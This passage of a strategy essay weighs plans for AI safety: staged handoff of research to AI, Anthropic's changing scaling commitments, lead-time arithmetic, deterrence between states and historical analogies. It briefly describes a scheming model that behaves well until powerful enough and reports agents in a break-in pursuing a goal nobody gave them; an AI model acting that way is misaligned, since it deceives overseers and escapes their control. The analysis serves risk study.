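Supporters of a handoff expect to grant trust gradually. In a comment on his plan, Clymer described an AI that would start as something like an intern, then become a new engineer, a research manager, and eventually the chief research officer. His timeline also includes a recovery phase after Magma begins deferring to AI, when people might still discover and reverse a mistake. Carlsmith suggests that AI research could run without waiting for approval while people review the work and step in only when they find a problem.

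This is a much better plan than a single handoff on a fixed date. Developers would learn from small mistakes at an early stage which tests to improve, and the intern would have little power to do harm. But the comparison with a career is somewhat misleading, because a company that promotes an AI will usually install a new and more capable model rather than give the same one a bigger job. The company can therefore infer less from the old model's good record than it could from the record of a person it promoted. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that spent six months on each stage would replace its intern with an engineer whose time horizon was about three times as long.

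Staged trust also works poorly against a model that behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. No number of successful months as an intern would rule out such a model, because a trustworthy model and a patient schemer would have the same record. Developers would need tests that could tell them apart, and shared failures do the most damage here. Stages are still worth having because many faults will show up early, but each stage needs its own test and a way to return to the previous one.

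The supporters also answer that a halt doesn't avoid the problem. MIRI's suggested exit conditions include years of successful alignment research, and if people can't do enough of it alone, they will want AI help during the halt too. Carlsmith considers the alternatives and thinks it unwise to rely on any of them. Alignment might be easy, AI progress might be slow enough for people to finish the work themselves, or a sustained pause might give them the time. People could also use AI to develop whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) and have the copies do the research.

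Someone who favours a halt can reply that needing AI help eventually is no reason to accept it this year. That seems right, and it brings the two families of plans closer than their supporters sometimes suggest. The main obstacles to a handoff today are that AI can't yet judge the hardest safety work, people have too few reliable ways to judge the AI, and new models arrive before anyone has finished checking the old ones. A few extra years would help with all three, even if they fully solved none.

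Greenblatt's plans show how much a safe handoff depends on time. In Plan A, a developer could spend 18 months checking one system and still have more than eight years left. In Plan C, the same check would take at least twice as long as the developer's whole lead. A developer that intends to hand over safely should therefore write down the shortest check it would accept and decide in advance what to do if it has less time than that. Clymer at least tells Magma what to do if it can't get a pause and rivals are about to overtake it decisively. Magma should stop competing, put its remaining chips and staff into safety, and tell governments why.

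## Testing plans that rely on a careful developer staying ahead

Clymer lets Magma drop out of the race because he considers that an acceptable result. In the third family of plans, dropping out would be close to a defeat, since a careful developer is supposed to do much of its good by being at the front. Anthropic is the main example of such a developer. Its leaders have repeatedly explained their reasoning and publicly changed parts of it, so a reader can see which assumptions failed and when.

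### The case for being at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates the reasoning that led to Anthropic's founding. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not any one of them takes part. How dangerous it is depends on how its builders train, test and guard it. A careful company can therefore make its own models safer and change how other companies behave. It publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt, and its reputation attracts talented people, which pushes rivals to match it.

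Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is strongest when the careful company leads. A lead also lets the careful company slow down if danger appears, without a careless rival overtaking it. People who want the United States to stay ahead of China make the same argument about countries.

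The plan needs four assumptions:

- The lead lasts long enough to be worth spending.
- Rivals copy the careful developer's standards.
- The developer keeps its promises when they become expensive.
- It recognises the danger while it still has time to slow down.

The first and third conditions are hard to satisfy together. A promise to stop matters most when rivals are close behind, and keeping it in that situation means giving up the lead.

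### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, the policy required Anthropic to add stricter protections against misuse and theft. It grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), describing ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but leaving ASL-4 and above largely undefined because nobody yet knew what later models would need. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place in time, it would temporarily pause training of more powerful models, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

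Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and would encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be helping by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company.

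The first two hopes held up fairly well. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks.

This is good evidence that rivals will copy a safety policy, but weaker evidence that the company they copy has to be ahead, because in late 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model. Amodei himself says the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind. A central objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that a company has less reason to race for first if it can set standards from second place. The rivals also copied the cheaper part of the policy, which was writing a framework. No company has yet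 shown that rivals would follow it into a long and expensive pause.

### January and February 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei defended the premise that powerful AI is coming anyway. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI is too valuable to them and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement.

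Amodei may be right about those governments, but he was predicting their behaviour from their incentives. Elsewhere in the same essay, he criticised people who predict from general incentives that AI systems will seek power, because he thought they underestimated how often neat arguments turn out to be wrong. The same caution applies to predictions about how China would respond to a serious offer of an agreement. Too much pessimism about diplomacy would also do more harm than too much pessimism about AI systems, because nobody would try the option that could have gained the most time, rather than the world losing some benefits for a few years.

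On February 24, Anthropic replaced the 2023 policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause on its own. It gave three reasons:

1. The thresholds were harder to read than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the result was still ambiguous. Studies of this kind take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
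2. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness and growth.
3. Some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which described the standard needed against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

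The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but doesn't treat them as binding. It also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, which outside experts review in some circumstances.

The revision is strong evidence against the assumption that promises survive competition. Anthropic had met its ASL-3 standard without excessive burden, so it had not yet had to choose between keeping its promise and staying at the frontier when it removed the promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now place no value on any developer's safety commitments.

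Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and announced the change openly, which was more honest. But a promise of this kind is supposed to restrain the company that makes it. A board member wrote that the new approach avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, the ropes work because the crew has orders to ignore Odysseus when he begs them to untie him. Anthropic had no one in that role and could rewrite its policy whenever it chose. It lists three further versions by the end of May.

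Anthropic also stopped assuming that a crossed threshold would persuade other people to act. A real danger might still look ambiguous to everyone, including the company best placed to see it. This damages the plan more than the broken promise does, because a developer that can't tell when it has reached the danger won't know when to use its lead.

### June to September 2026

On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors, which they called full recursive self-improvement. Clark told CNN that his position was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Quartz (2026) reports that the company now wanted the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development so that society and alignment research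 could catch up.

Amodei revised his view of regulation in the same month. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could not tell which form the dangers would take and feared that early laws would miss them, so it supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model convinced him that the dangers had arrived. He now wanted the government to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft: it would require testing by qualified outsiders and could block a model that is too dangerous. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

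Two assumptions had changed since the winter: the ability to slow down was now worth having, and the danger was clear enough to justify binding rules. But a company can want the option to slow down without changing anything today, and Anthropic kept training frontier models. Fudan University (2026) points out that days before the June report, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing shows that the company was acquiring thousands of new owners with a financial interest in fast progress while it asked for a way to slow down, though it doesn't prove that the warning was insincere.

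That summer, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to control the pace of frontier AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had shown him how a large group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. He worried that within six to 12 months, a similar but more skilled group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

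He also explained that he had opposed a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Current models, he wrote, can teach researchers a great deal about what can go wrong, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about the value of time. It also implies that a careful developer should expect its view of slowing down to change as models improve, which is a reason to prepare to slow down before doing so seems useful.

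The whole plan had depended on Anthropic's assumption that a company could move at full speed as long as it also invested heavily in safety. Amodei gave up that assumption in September and now thought that safety work could not keep up unless capabilities progress slowed.

### Evaluators with badges and a ladder of agreements

The essay proposes that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that democratic countries help their companies agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and that the United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

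Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for rivals. The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, would have much the same access as employees, including offices, access badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. By November the company had begun working with them.

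Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The evaluators have no such backing. They could catch a company that broke its rules in secret, which is valuable, but in February Anthropic changed its rules in public, and no evaluator could have stopped it. To support a promise that has to survive competition, evaluators would need a law that made certain changes illegal.

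The third step has its own ladder of agreements, ordered by difficulty:

1. Governments ban certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. They test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. They agree to a full pause.

A ladder is sensible because governments can start with something easy and learn to check one another's compliance. But the first two rungs don't slow AI development, so they don't provide the time Amodei says he needs. The lowest rung could also be weaker than it looks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an obviously dangerous activity but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

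Amodei argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison works for incentives, since each side could keep its deterrent and still be safer. It works less well for inspection, because satellites could count missile silos, but a government would need to see inside a rival's research to know how quickly the rival's AI was improving its successors.

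Through all these revisions, Anthropic kept training frontier models, publishing safety research and supporting controls on chip exports to China. Until September, when an assumption failed, the company mostly changed what it asked of others: first transparency laws, then the power to block models, then the option to pause. The one revision in that period that changed its own obligations, in February, loosened them. The first new restrictions on its own research came in the autumn.

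### How rivals responded

Rivals did follow in September, at least in words. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down, and that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model that same week to strengthen safeguards. Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too.

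This is the best evidence so far for the assumption that rivals copy a careful developer. It isn't conclusive, because the rivals had their own reasons for endorsing a slowdown. OpenAI's agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI had to respond to it whatever Amodei wrote. The endorsements were also vague about how much anyone would slow down.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that the plan would concentrate power. The worry is reasonable because a slowdown is easiest to arrange among a few companies, and those companies can afford expensive tests and evaluators more easily than newcomers can. Limiting the strictest rules to the largest developers would reduce costs for small companies, but it would do less to limit the influence that leading companies gain by helping to write the rules.

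Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown that keeps the companies in their current order benefits whichever is in the lead. OpenAI said it would hold off on its own listing that year while it worked on safety, but Anthropic went ahead with its listing.

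The companies also faced a legal obstacle. On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

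Both are right about different things. A company can slow itself down without anyone's permission, but it can't safely agree to slow down in return for its rivals' promise to do the same. A company that fears losing its lead needs that kind of agreement. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep such talks vague. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety research but probably not for an agreed speed limit, so the second step of Amodei's plan depends on Congress.

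### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose a developer is six months ahead and its rivals keep going at full speed. If it stops, they catch up in six months. If it works at half speed, they catch up in a year, but in that year it makes progress that would have taken six months at full speed, so it still gains only six extra months. At three-quarters speed, it stays ahead for two years and again gains only six extra months.

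A developer with a lead of *L* months that slows to a fraction *s* of its rivals' speed stays ahead for *L*/(1 − *s*) months. During that time, it falls behind its own original schedule by (1 − *s*) × *L*/(1 − *s*) = *L* months. Slowing down less lets the developer spread this delay over a longer period, but the total delay can't exceed the lead if the developer is to stay ahead.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up with a paused United States in around six months, half of his lower figure. Export controls could lengthen the lead by making chips scarce in China. Theft could end it suddenly, and Anthropic has called the RAND standard designed to stop theft by the most capable states out of reach. The rest of the time has to come from China slowing down too. In January, Amodei couldn't see how anyone would persuade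 authoritarian governments to stop. On December 6, he still called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low", "but we should try", as AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the country would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. By the arithmetic above, each month of that first pause would use up a month of the lead unless China responded. Whether the pause is worth the lost lead depends on whether a visible sacrifice makes China more willing to negotiate, which nobody has tested.

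In his November essay, Amodei proposed some smaller restrictions, including a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would immediately begin waiting 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

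Lifland's team modelled the effect of the two waiting periods, assuming that developers applied them throughout the period of rapid progress. These are its median estimates:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, proposed for law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, adopted by Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

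The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research would continue, although the team thinks its model slightly understates this effect. All the estimates are very uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of models, which would bring the total wait to 84 days. Lifland's estimates are lower, probably because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

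Lifland welcomes even a short wait, partly because it lets Anthropic practise a method that a law might later require. But the wait uses only a small part of the company's lead. Anthropic says this period is the most treacherous part of the journey, and it has so far chosen to wait about two to four weeks.

### The charge that Anthropic is not safe

On November 18, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement says Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, and included the computer scientist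 Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures by November 24.

Amodei's November essay, published 12 days after the statement, gives Anthropic's side. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that the company has handled this tension imperfectly. But he says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead to do what it thought was right, and that its record supports the strategy. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

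That last sentence restores a less specific version of the 2023 promise. The original policy named capabilities and safeguards, though its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. The new one depends on what the company's leaders believe, and gives outsiders no way to tell what evidence would change their minds. By then, the leaders would also have large investments and thousands of shareholders to consider.

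The statement doesn't settle, however, whether the world would be safer without Anthropic. Its signers could be right that the company is unsafe by any sensible standard while Amodei is right that it makes its rivals safer. Judging the plan requires weighing how much earlier dangerous AI arrives because Anthropic competes against how much less dangerous it is because rivals adopt Anthropic's practices, and neither side has offered an estimate. If Anthropic's competition brings dangerous AI forward by six months, for example, those practices have to be worth more than six months of additional safety research.

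### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI gave a different answer to the problem of a race in its 2018 charter. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. It said it would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

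OpenAI's clause is attractive because it doesn't require any company to keep a lead. If the second company joins the first, the first can slow down without fearing the second, and their safety staff can work on the same system. Under its original promise, Anthropic would have lost its place while its rivals carried on, whereas OpenAI's clause would remove a rival.

OpenAI would still have to keep its commitment to help a rival under competitive pressure, and it decides which rivals are safety-conscious enough. AI company leaders usually believe they are more careful than their competitors, or they would have joined one of them. If every company believes this, each will expect help and none will offer it. The typical condition for triggering the commitment could already be close. In June, Amodei thought powerful AI might be a year or two away if current trends continued. Yet OpenAI's leaders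 responded to his September essay by supporting a slower pace for everyone, which is easier than helping Anthropic win.

### When a country tries to stay ahead

A democratic country can follow the same plan by getting ahead in AI, keeping authoritarian rivals from catching up, and using the time to make its systems safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would act to stop it.

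Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a country that built superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control, and that everyone might suffer if it didn't. A rival loses in both cases, so it has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each major power can do this to the others, none can make a successful bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

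They think roughly this situation already exists and want to make it more stable. Governments should make clear how they would escalate, and build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists, and competing economically, for instance by making more chips at home.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. A rival may not know how close a project is, particularly if the decisive progress comes from better algorithms inside a company rather than a new data centre that satellites can see. Sabotage might cause only a short delay, because a developer can copy its models and spread its computing across many sites. No clear line separates a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial competition, so the two sides could disagree about whether anyone had crossed it. Nuclear deterrence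 relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas here a government has to attack first, on uncertain evidence, and possibly against a country with nuclear weapons.

Defenders can answer that deterrence doesn't need certainty. A government might hold back if it saw a fair chance that rivals would wreck a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars. That seems right, but uncertainty also affects the government deciding whether to strike. Suppose it thinks a rival's dominance would be ten times as bad as the conflict a strike would start. A strike that was sure to work would look worthwhile if the government saw more than a 10% chance that the rival was about to win. If the strike had only an even chance of working, the threshold would rise to 20%. A government with stakes like these could therefore attack a project that was far from success.

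This is a serious problem for a country that wants a lead so that it can be careful later. It starts by buying chips, speeding up research, and trying to deny both to its rivals, as a country seeking dominance would. Rivals can't see that its intentions are good, and American evaluators inside American companies would not reassure China much. Amodei welcomes the White House's September steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China, which might prevent some misunderstandings. He also wants to keep the export controls, which China may well read as evidence that the United States is trying to win. Rivals would be most tempted to attack when they thought the leader was about to succeed, during the same months that the plan sets aside for caution.

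## Choosing present actions that survive a broken assumption

Many early steps in a backward-chained plan are risky because much of their value depends on steps that other people have yet to take. For example, a country that buys chips to get ahead in AI, intending to be careful later, gains little if the careful period never comes, and it has also made its rivals hurry. If a later assumption fails, an early step may keep some of its value, lose all of it, or do harm. Planners can often work out in advance which outcome to expect.

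### Resources that fit only one plan

People, money and equipment can become too specialised to redirect. A group that has spent five years on chip tracking has engineers who understand chip registries, contacts in government, and donors who gave money for this purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats it as plausible that the computing power needed for dangerous AI will fall quickly. If it does, compute caps would weaken and the engineers' expertise would lose much of its value. The government contacts would still be useful, but the donors might not agree to fund different work.

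Japan's navy had the same problem on a much larger scale. In May 1905, it destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima, sinking 21 ships and capturing six, and Russia soon agreed to peace talks. *Japanese Strategy and Operational Art at Pearl Harbor* (Killey, 1995) describes the navy's strategy from 1909 for a war with the United States, which was to let the American fleet cross the Pacific and destroy it in one great battle near Japan. The navy designed its ships for that battle, giving up range, armour and living space for firepower and speed.

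In 1941, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto moved the opening attack several thousand miles east, to Pearl Harbor. Killey argues that this partly cancelled three decades of preparation, because the navy now had to fight far from home with ships designed for home waters.

The focus on a fleet battle also left Japan's merchant ships exposed. Japan went to war largely for the oil and rubber of Southeast Asia, which it could bring home only by sea. But the navy used its submarines mainly against enemy warships and assigned few vessels to escort duty. It didn't create a central command for convoys until November 1943. American submarines eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

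The plan depended on the United States making peace after a great defeat at sea, as Russia had. Major (2022), in *Ghosts of Tsushima or Kobayashi Maru?*, describes the Japanese navy's attempts to inflict that defeat. At Midway in June 1942, it lost four of its six best aircraft carriers. It tried again in the Philippine Sea in June 1944 and at Leyte Gulf that October, where it lost four more carriers, three battleships, nine cruisers and ten destroyers. Even a complete victory at Midway would probably not have brought peace, because by June 1943 the United States could build new carriers almost ten times as fast as Japan.

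One objection is that the plan may have been Japan's best chance. Japan's leaders knew they couldn't win a long war. To keep their empire, they could try to persuade the Western powers to leave it alone, deter them, defeat their armies on land, or control the sea. If control of the sea offered the best odds, building a fleet to win it was reasonable even though the plan failed. Killey partly agrees, calling the original strategy sound because the American fleet would have arrived far from its bases after losing ships on the way. Major thinks Japan could not have won with any strategy.

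This is a good reply to anyone who judges the plan only by its result, but it doesn't excuse the neglect of shipping. A fleet waiting for a decisive battle still needs oil, so escorts would have helped in a short war, a long one, or one that ended in negotiations. If no military plan had decent odds, Japan's best chance was to avoid the war. Killey concludes that a country so much weaker than its opponent should have pursued its aims through diplomacy.

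The United States had also expected a decisive fleet battle. Its losses at Pearl Harbor forced it to improvise, and it advanced across the Pacific by taking one group of islands after another. It could change its strategy because its shipyards could replace what it had lost. Most AI safety organisations are more like Japan in this respect. A nonprofit with 20 staff and two years of funding may not have the resources to try a second strategy if its first one fails.

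### When a step replaces its purpose

The attack on Pearl Harbor sank or damaged all eight battleships there, which was much of what Yamamoto wanted. But the purpose of attacking the fleet was to make Americans less willing to interfere in Asia, and the attack had the opposite effect. Killey points out that Japan's leaders had no evidence that destroying part of the fleet would change American opinion as they hoped. They did not think they could defeat the United States, and they didn't need to in order to negotiate a settlement. Destroying the fleet had started as a means to that settlement, but the navy pursued it as if it were the goal.

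An organisation can keep pursuing a target without noticing that the reason for it no longer holds. Suppose a group that wants fewer wars campaigns for a smaller defense budget. It hires budget analysts and reports to its donors how many billions it has helped to cut. If its researchers later find that diplomacy prevents more wars, the analysts will still have good results to report each year. AI safety groups have similarly convenient measures, such as the number of chips registered, bills passed or models tested. One precaution is to write the reason beside each target. If the target is "Register 90% of advanced chips, because training dangerous models takes many chips", readers can see that it should be reconsidered once dangerous models can be trained on few chips.

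Planners also need tests that can show their plan failing. In January 1941, Yamamoto wrote that the navy had never won convincingly in its war games of the decisive battle. The organisers usually stopped a game once Japan's forces seemed likely to waste away gradually. He still planned for such a battle at Midway. Major explains the navy's persistence by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts a belief, and by the way members of a group support one another in ignoring that evidence. This may well be part of the explanation, but the navy had also built its fleet for one kind of battle, and giving up the plan would have meant admitting that much of the fleet was the wrong kind.

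### Half-finished plans

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best. They showed that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting more of the other conditions may make things worse. A common example is a monopoly that pollutes a river. The monopoly limits its output to keep prices high, which also limits the pollution. A government wants both competition and a clean river, so it breaks up the monopoly and plans to regulate pollution later. If the regulation never passes, the new competitors produce more and the river gets dirtier.

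The theory doesn't say that half a plan is always worse than none. It says that planners can't assume half a plan is better just because the whole plan is good. For instance, a developer might build an automated AI researcher and then seek an agreement with rivals to slow down while everyone checks such systems. Let the value of doing nothing be 0, the value of both steps together be 10, the value of the agreement alone be 2, and the value of the AI researcher alone be −5, because it speeds up the race. If the developer builds the AI researcher first, and the agreement follows with probability *q*, the expected value is:

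10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 5

Building the AI researcher first has positive expected value only if the chance of an agreement is above one in three. Seeking the agreement first has no such threshold, because the agreement is useful even if nobody builds the AI researcher. When planners have a choice, they should therefore start with the step that would do the least harm if the other never followed. They don't always have a choice, since rivals may refuse to negotiate with a developer that has nothing to offer.

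Plans made in 1945 for world control of nuclear weapons show how much the timing of a step can matter. Convergence Analysis quotes *The Bomb and Civilization*, an essay that the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In his end state, an international authority would control all uranium and have the sole power to make atomic bombs. To get there, the United States would use its temporary superiority to insist that every country disarm or join it in a close military alliance. Russell accepted that this might take one or two wars, which he expected to be short.

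Russell's policy depended on an American monopoly on atomic bombs. He wrote that the United States could enforce the policy "during the next few years", because Russia and the British Empire would soon start making their own bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949. An American ultimatum in 1946 would have come from the only country with atomic bombs, but by 1950 the same ultimatum would have risked a nuclear exchange. A careful AI developer could lose its lead just as decisively, with less warning of when.

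Albert Einstein thought preventive war was a terrible option even while the American nuclear monopoly lasted. He argued that forcing the Soviet Union to surrender would require a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, and that the winners would inherit a ruined continent and have to police the Soviet Union for generations. He wanted to offer the Soviet bloc a place in a federal world government instead. He thought that if it refused, the world would have lost nothing, and events during a period of armed peace might lead it to accept later.

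Einstein's offer was more robust than Russell's ultimatum because it didn't need the monopoly and did little harm if nobody accepted it. But surviving one broken assumption doesn't help a plan much if another breaks too, and the offer still failed because it needed governments to give up sovereignty, which they would not do.

In June 1946, at the United Nations, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before the controls took effect, and the United States wanted the controls first. The Americans were afraid of disarming without getting inspections, and the Soviets were afraid of accepting inspections while the Americans kept their bombs. Negotiators can reduce this fear by dividing the plan into small exchanges, so that neither side loses much if the other stops. That would probably have been hard in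 1946, when one side had a few bombs and the other had none.

### When another plan breaks the link

An assumption can also fail because somebody else's plan worked. Suppose one group, fearing that a few companies will control powerful AI, persuades developers to make their models publicly downloadable. A second group's plan for halting AI development assumes that inspectors can find the most capable models. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so the first group's success damages the second group's plan.

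Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* describes a similar conflict within American AI policy. Some people would count it as a victory if the world ran on free or very cheap American models, while others want American companies to charge high prices. A government could partly satisfy both by having companies charge for their best models and give away slightly weaker ones. But Leicht thinks notions of victory conflict more often than they can be combined, and that the most obvious conflict today is between national security and economic aims.

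Organisations that publish their theories of victory, as Convergence Analysis recommends, should also list the assumptions behind them. A group that favours open models may never agree with a group that favours a halt, but it can read the other group's list and see which assumptions its own success would make false. Sometimes it could avoid this without giving up much, for example by supporting the release of small models and opposing the release of those most useful for building weapons.

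### Comparing two actions

A planner can now compare a specialised action with a robust one. Action A is worth 10 if the favoured plan's assumptions hold and −4 if they don't. It might be training 30 inspectors for one particular kind of treaty. Action B, perhaps improving security at AI developers, is worth 3 if the assumptions hold and 2.5 if they don't. If *p* is the probability that the assumptions hold, the expected values are:

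A = 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 4

B = 3*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) = 2.5 + 0.5*p*

| Probability that the assumptions hold | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| About 48% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 2.65 |

At 80% confidence, choosing B for safety's sake would lose more than half of the value. At 30%, A is barely worth doing. The planner only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below 48%.

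Many planners will have a plan with less than a 48% chance of working without realising it. The six-step plan in the earlier example had a 26% chance, or about 41% with a shared cause, and B is the better choice in both cases. Six independent steps would each need a probability of about 89% for the plan to reach 48%.

The answer also depends heavily on how bad A is when the plan fails:

| Value of A if the assumptions fail | Probability above which A beats B |
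|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| −4 | 48% |
| −10 | 64% |
| −20 | 76% |

An action that would only become useless if the plan failed can be worth trying even when the plan will probably fail, but one that would then do serious harm needs a plan that will probably succeed. Planners who write only "this would no longer help" beside a failed assumption are treating every action as if it could become useless but not harmful.

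Changing A may be better than abandoning it. The group could train its inspectors in general auditing as well as in the details of the treaty. This would make them somewhat less expert in the treaty, so suppose the action is now worth 8 if the assumptions hold and 0 if they don't. This flexible version, which wasn't on the original list, beats B when the probability that the assumptions hold is above 33% and beats the original A when it is below 67%, so it is the best of the three between those values.

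All these values are guesses, and a group that likes A will tend to guess high. An outsider can help by estimating how much A would be worth if the plan fails, since A's supporters have the least reason to think about that value.

### Objectives that help under several plans

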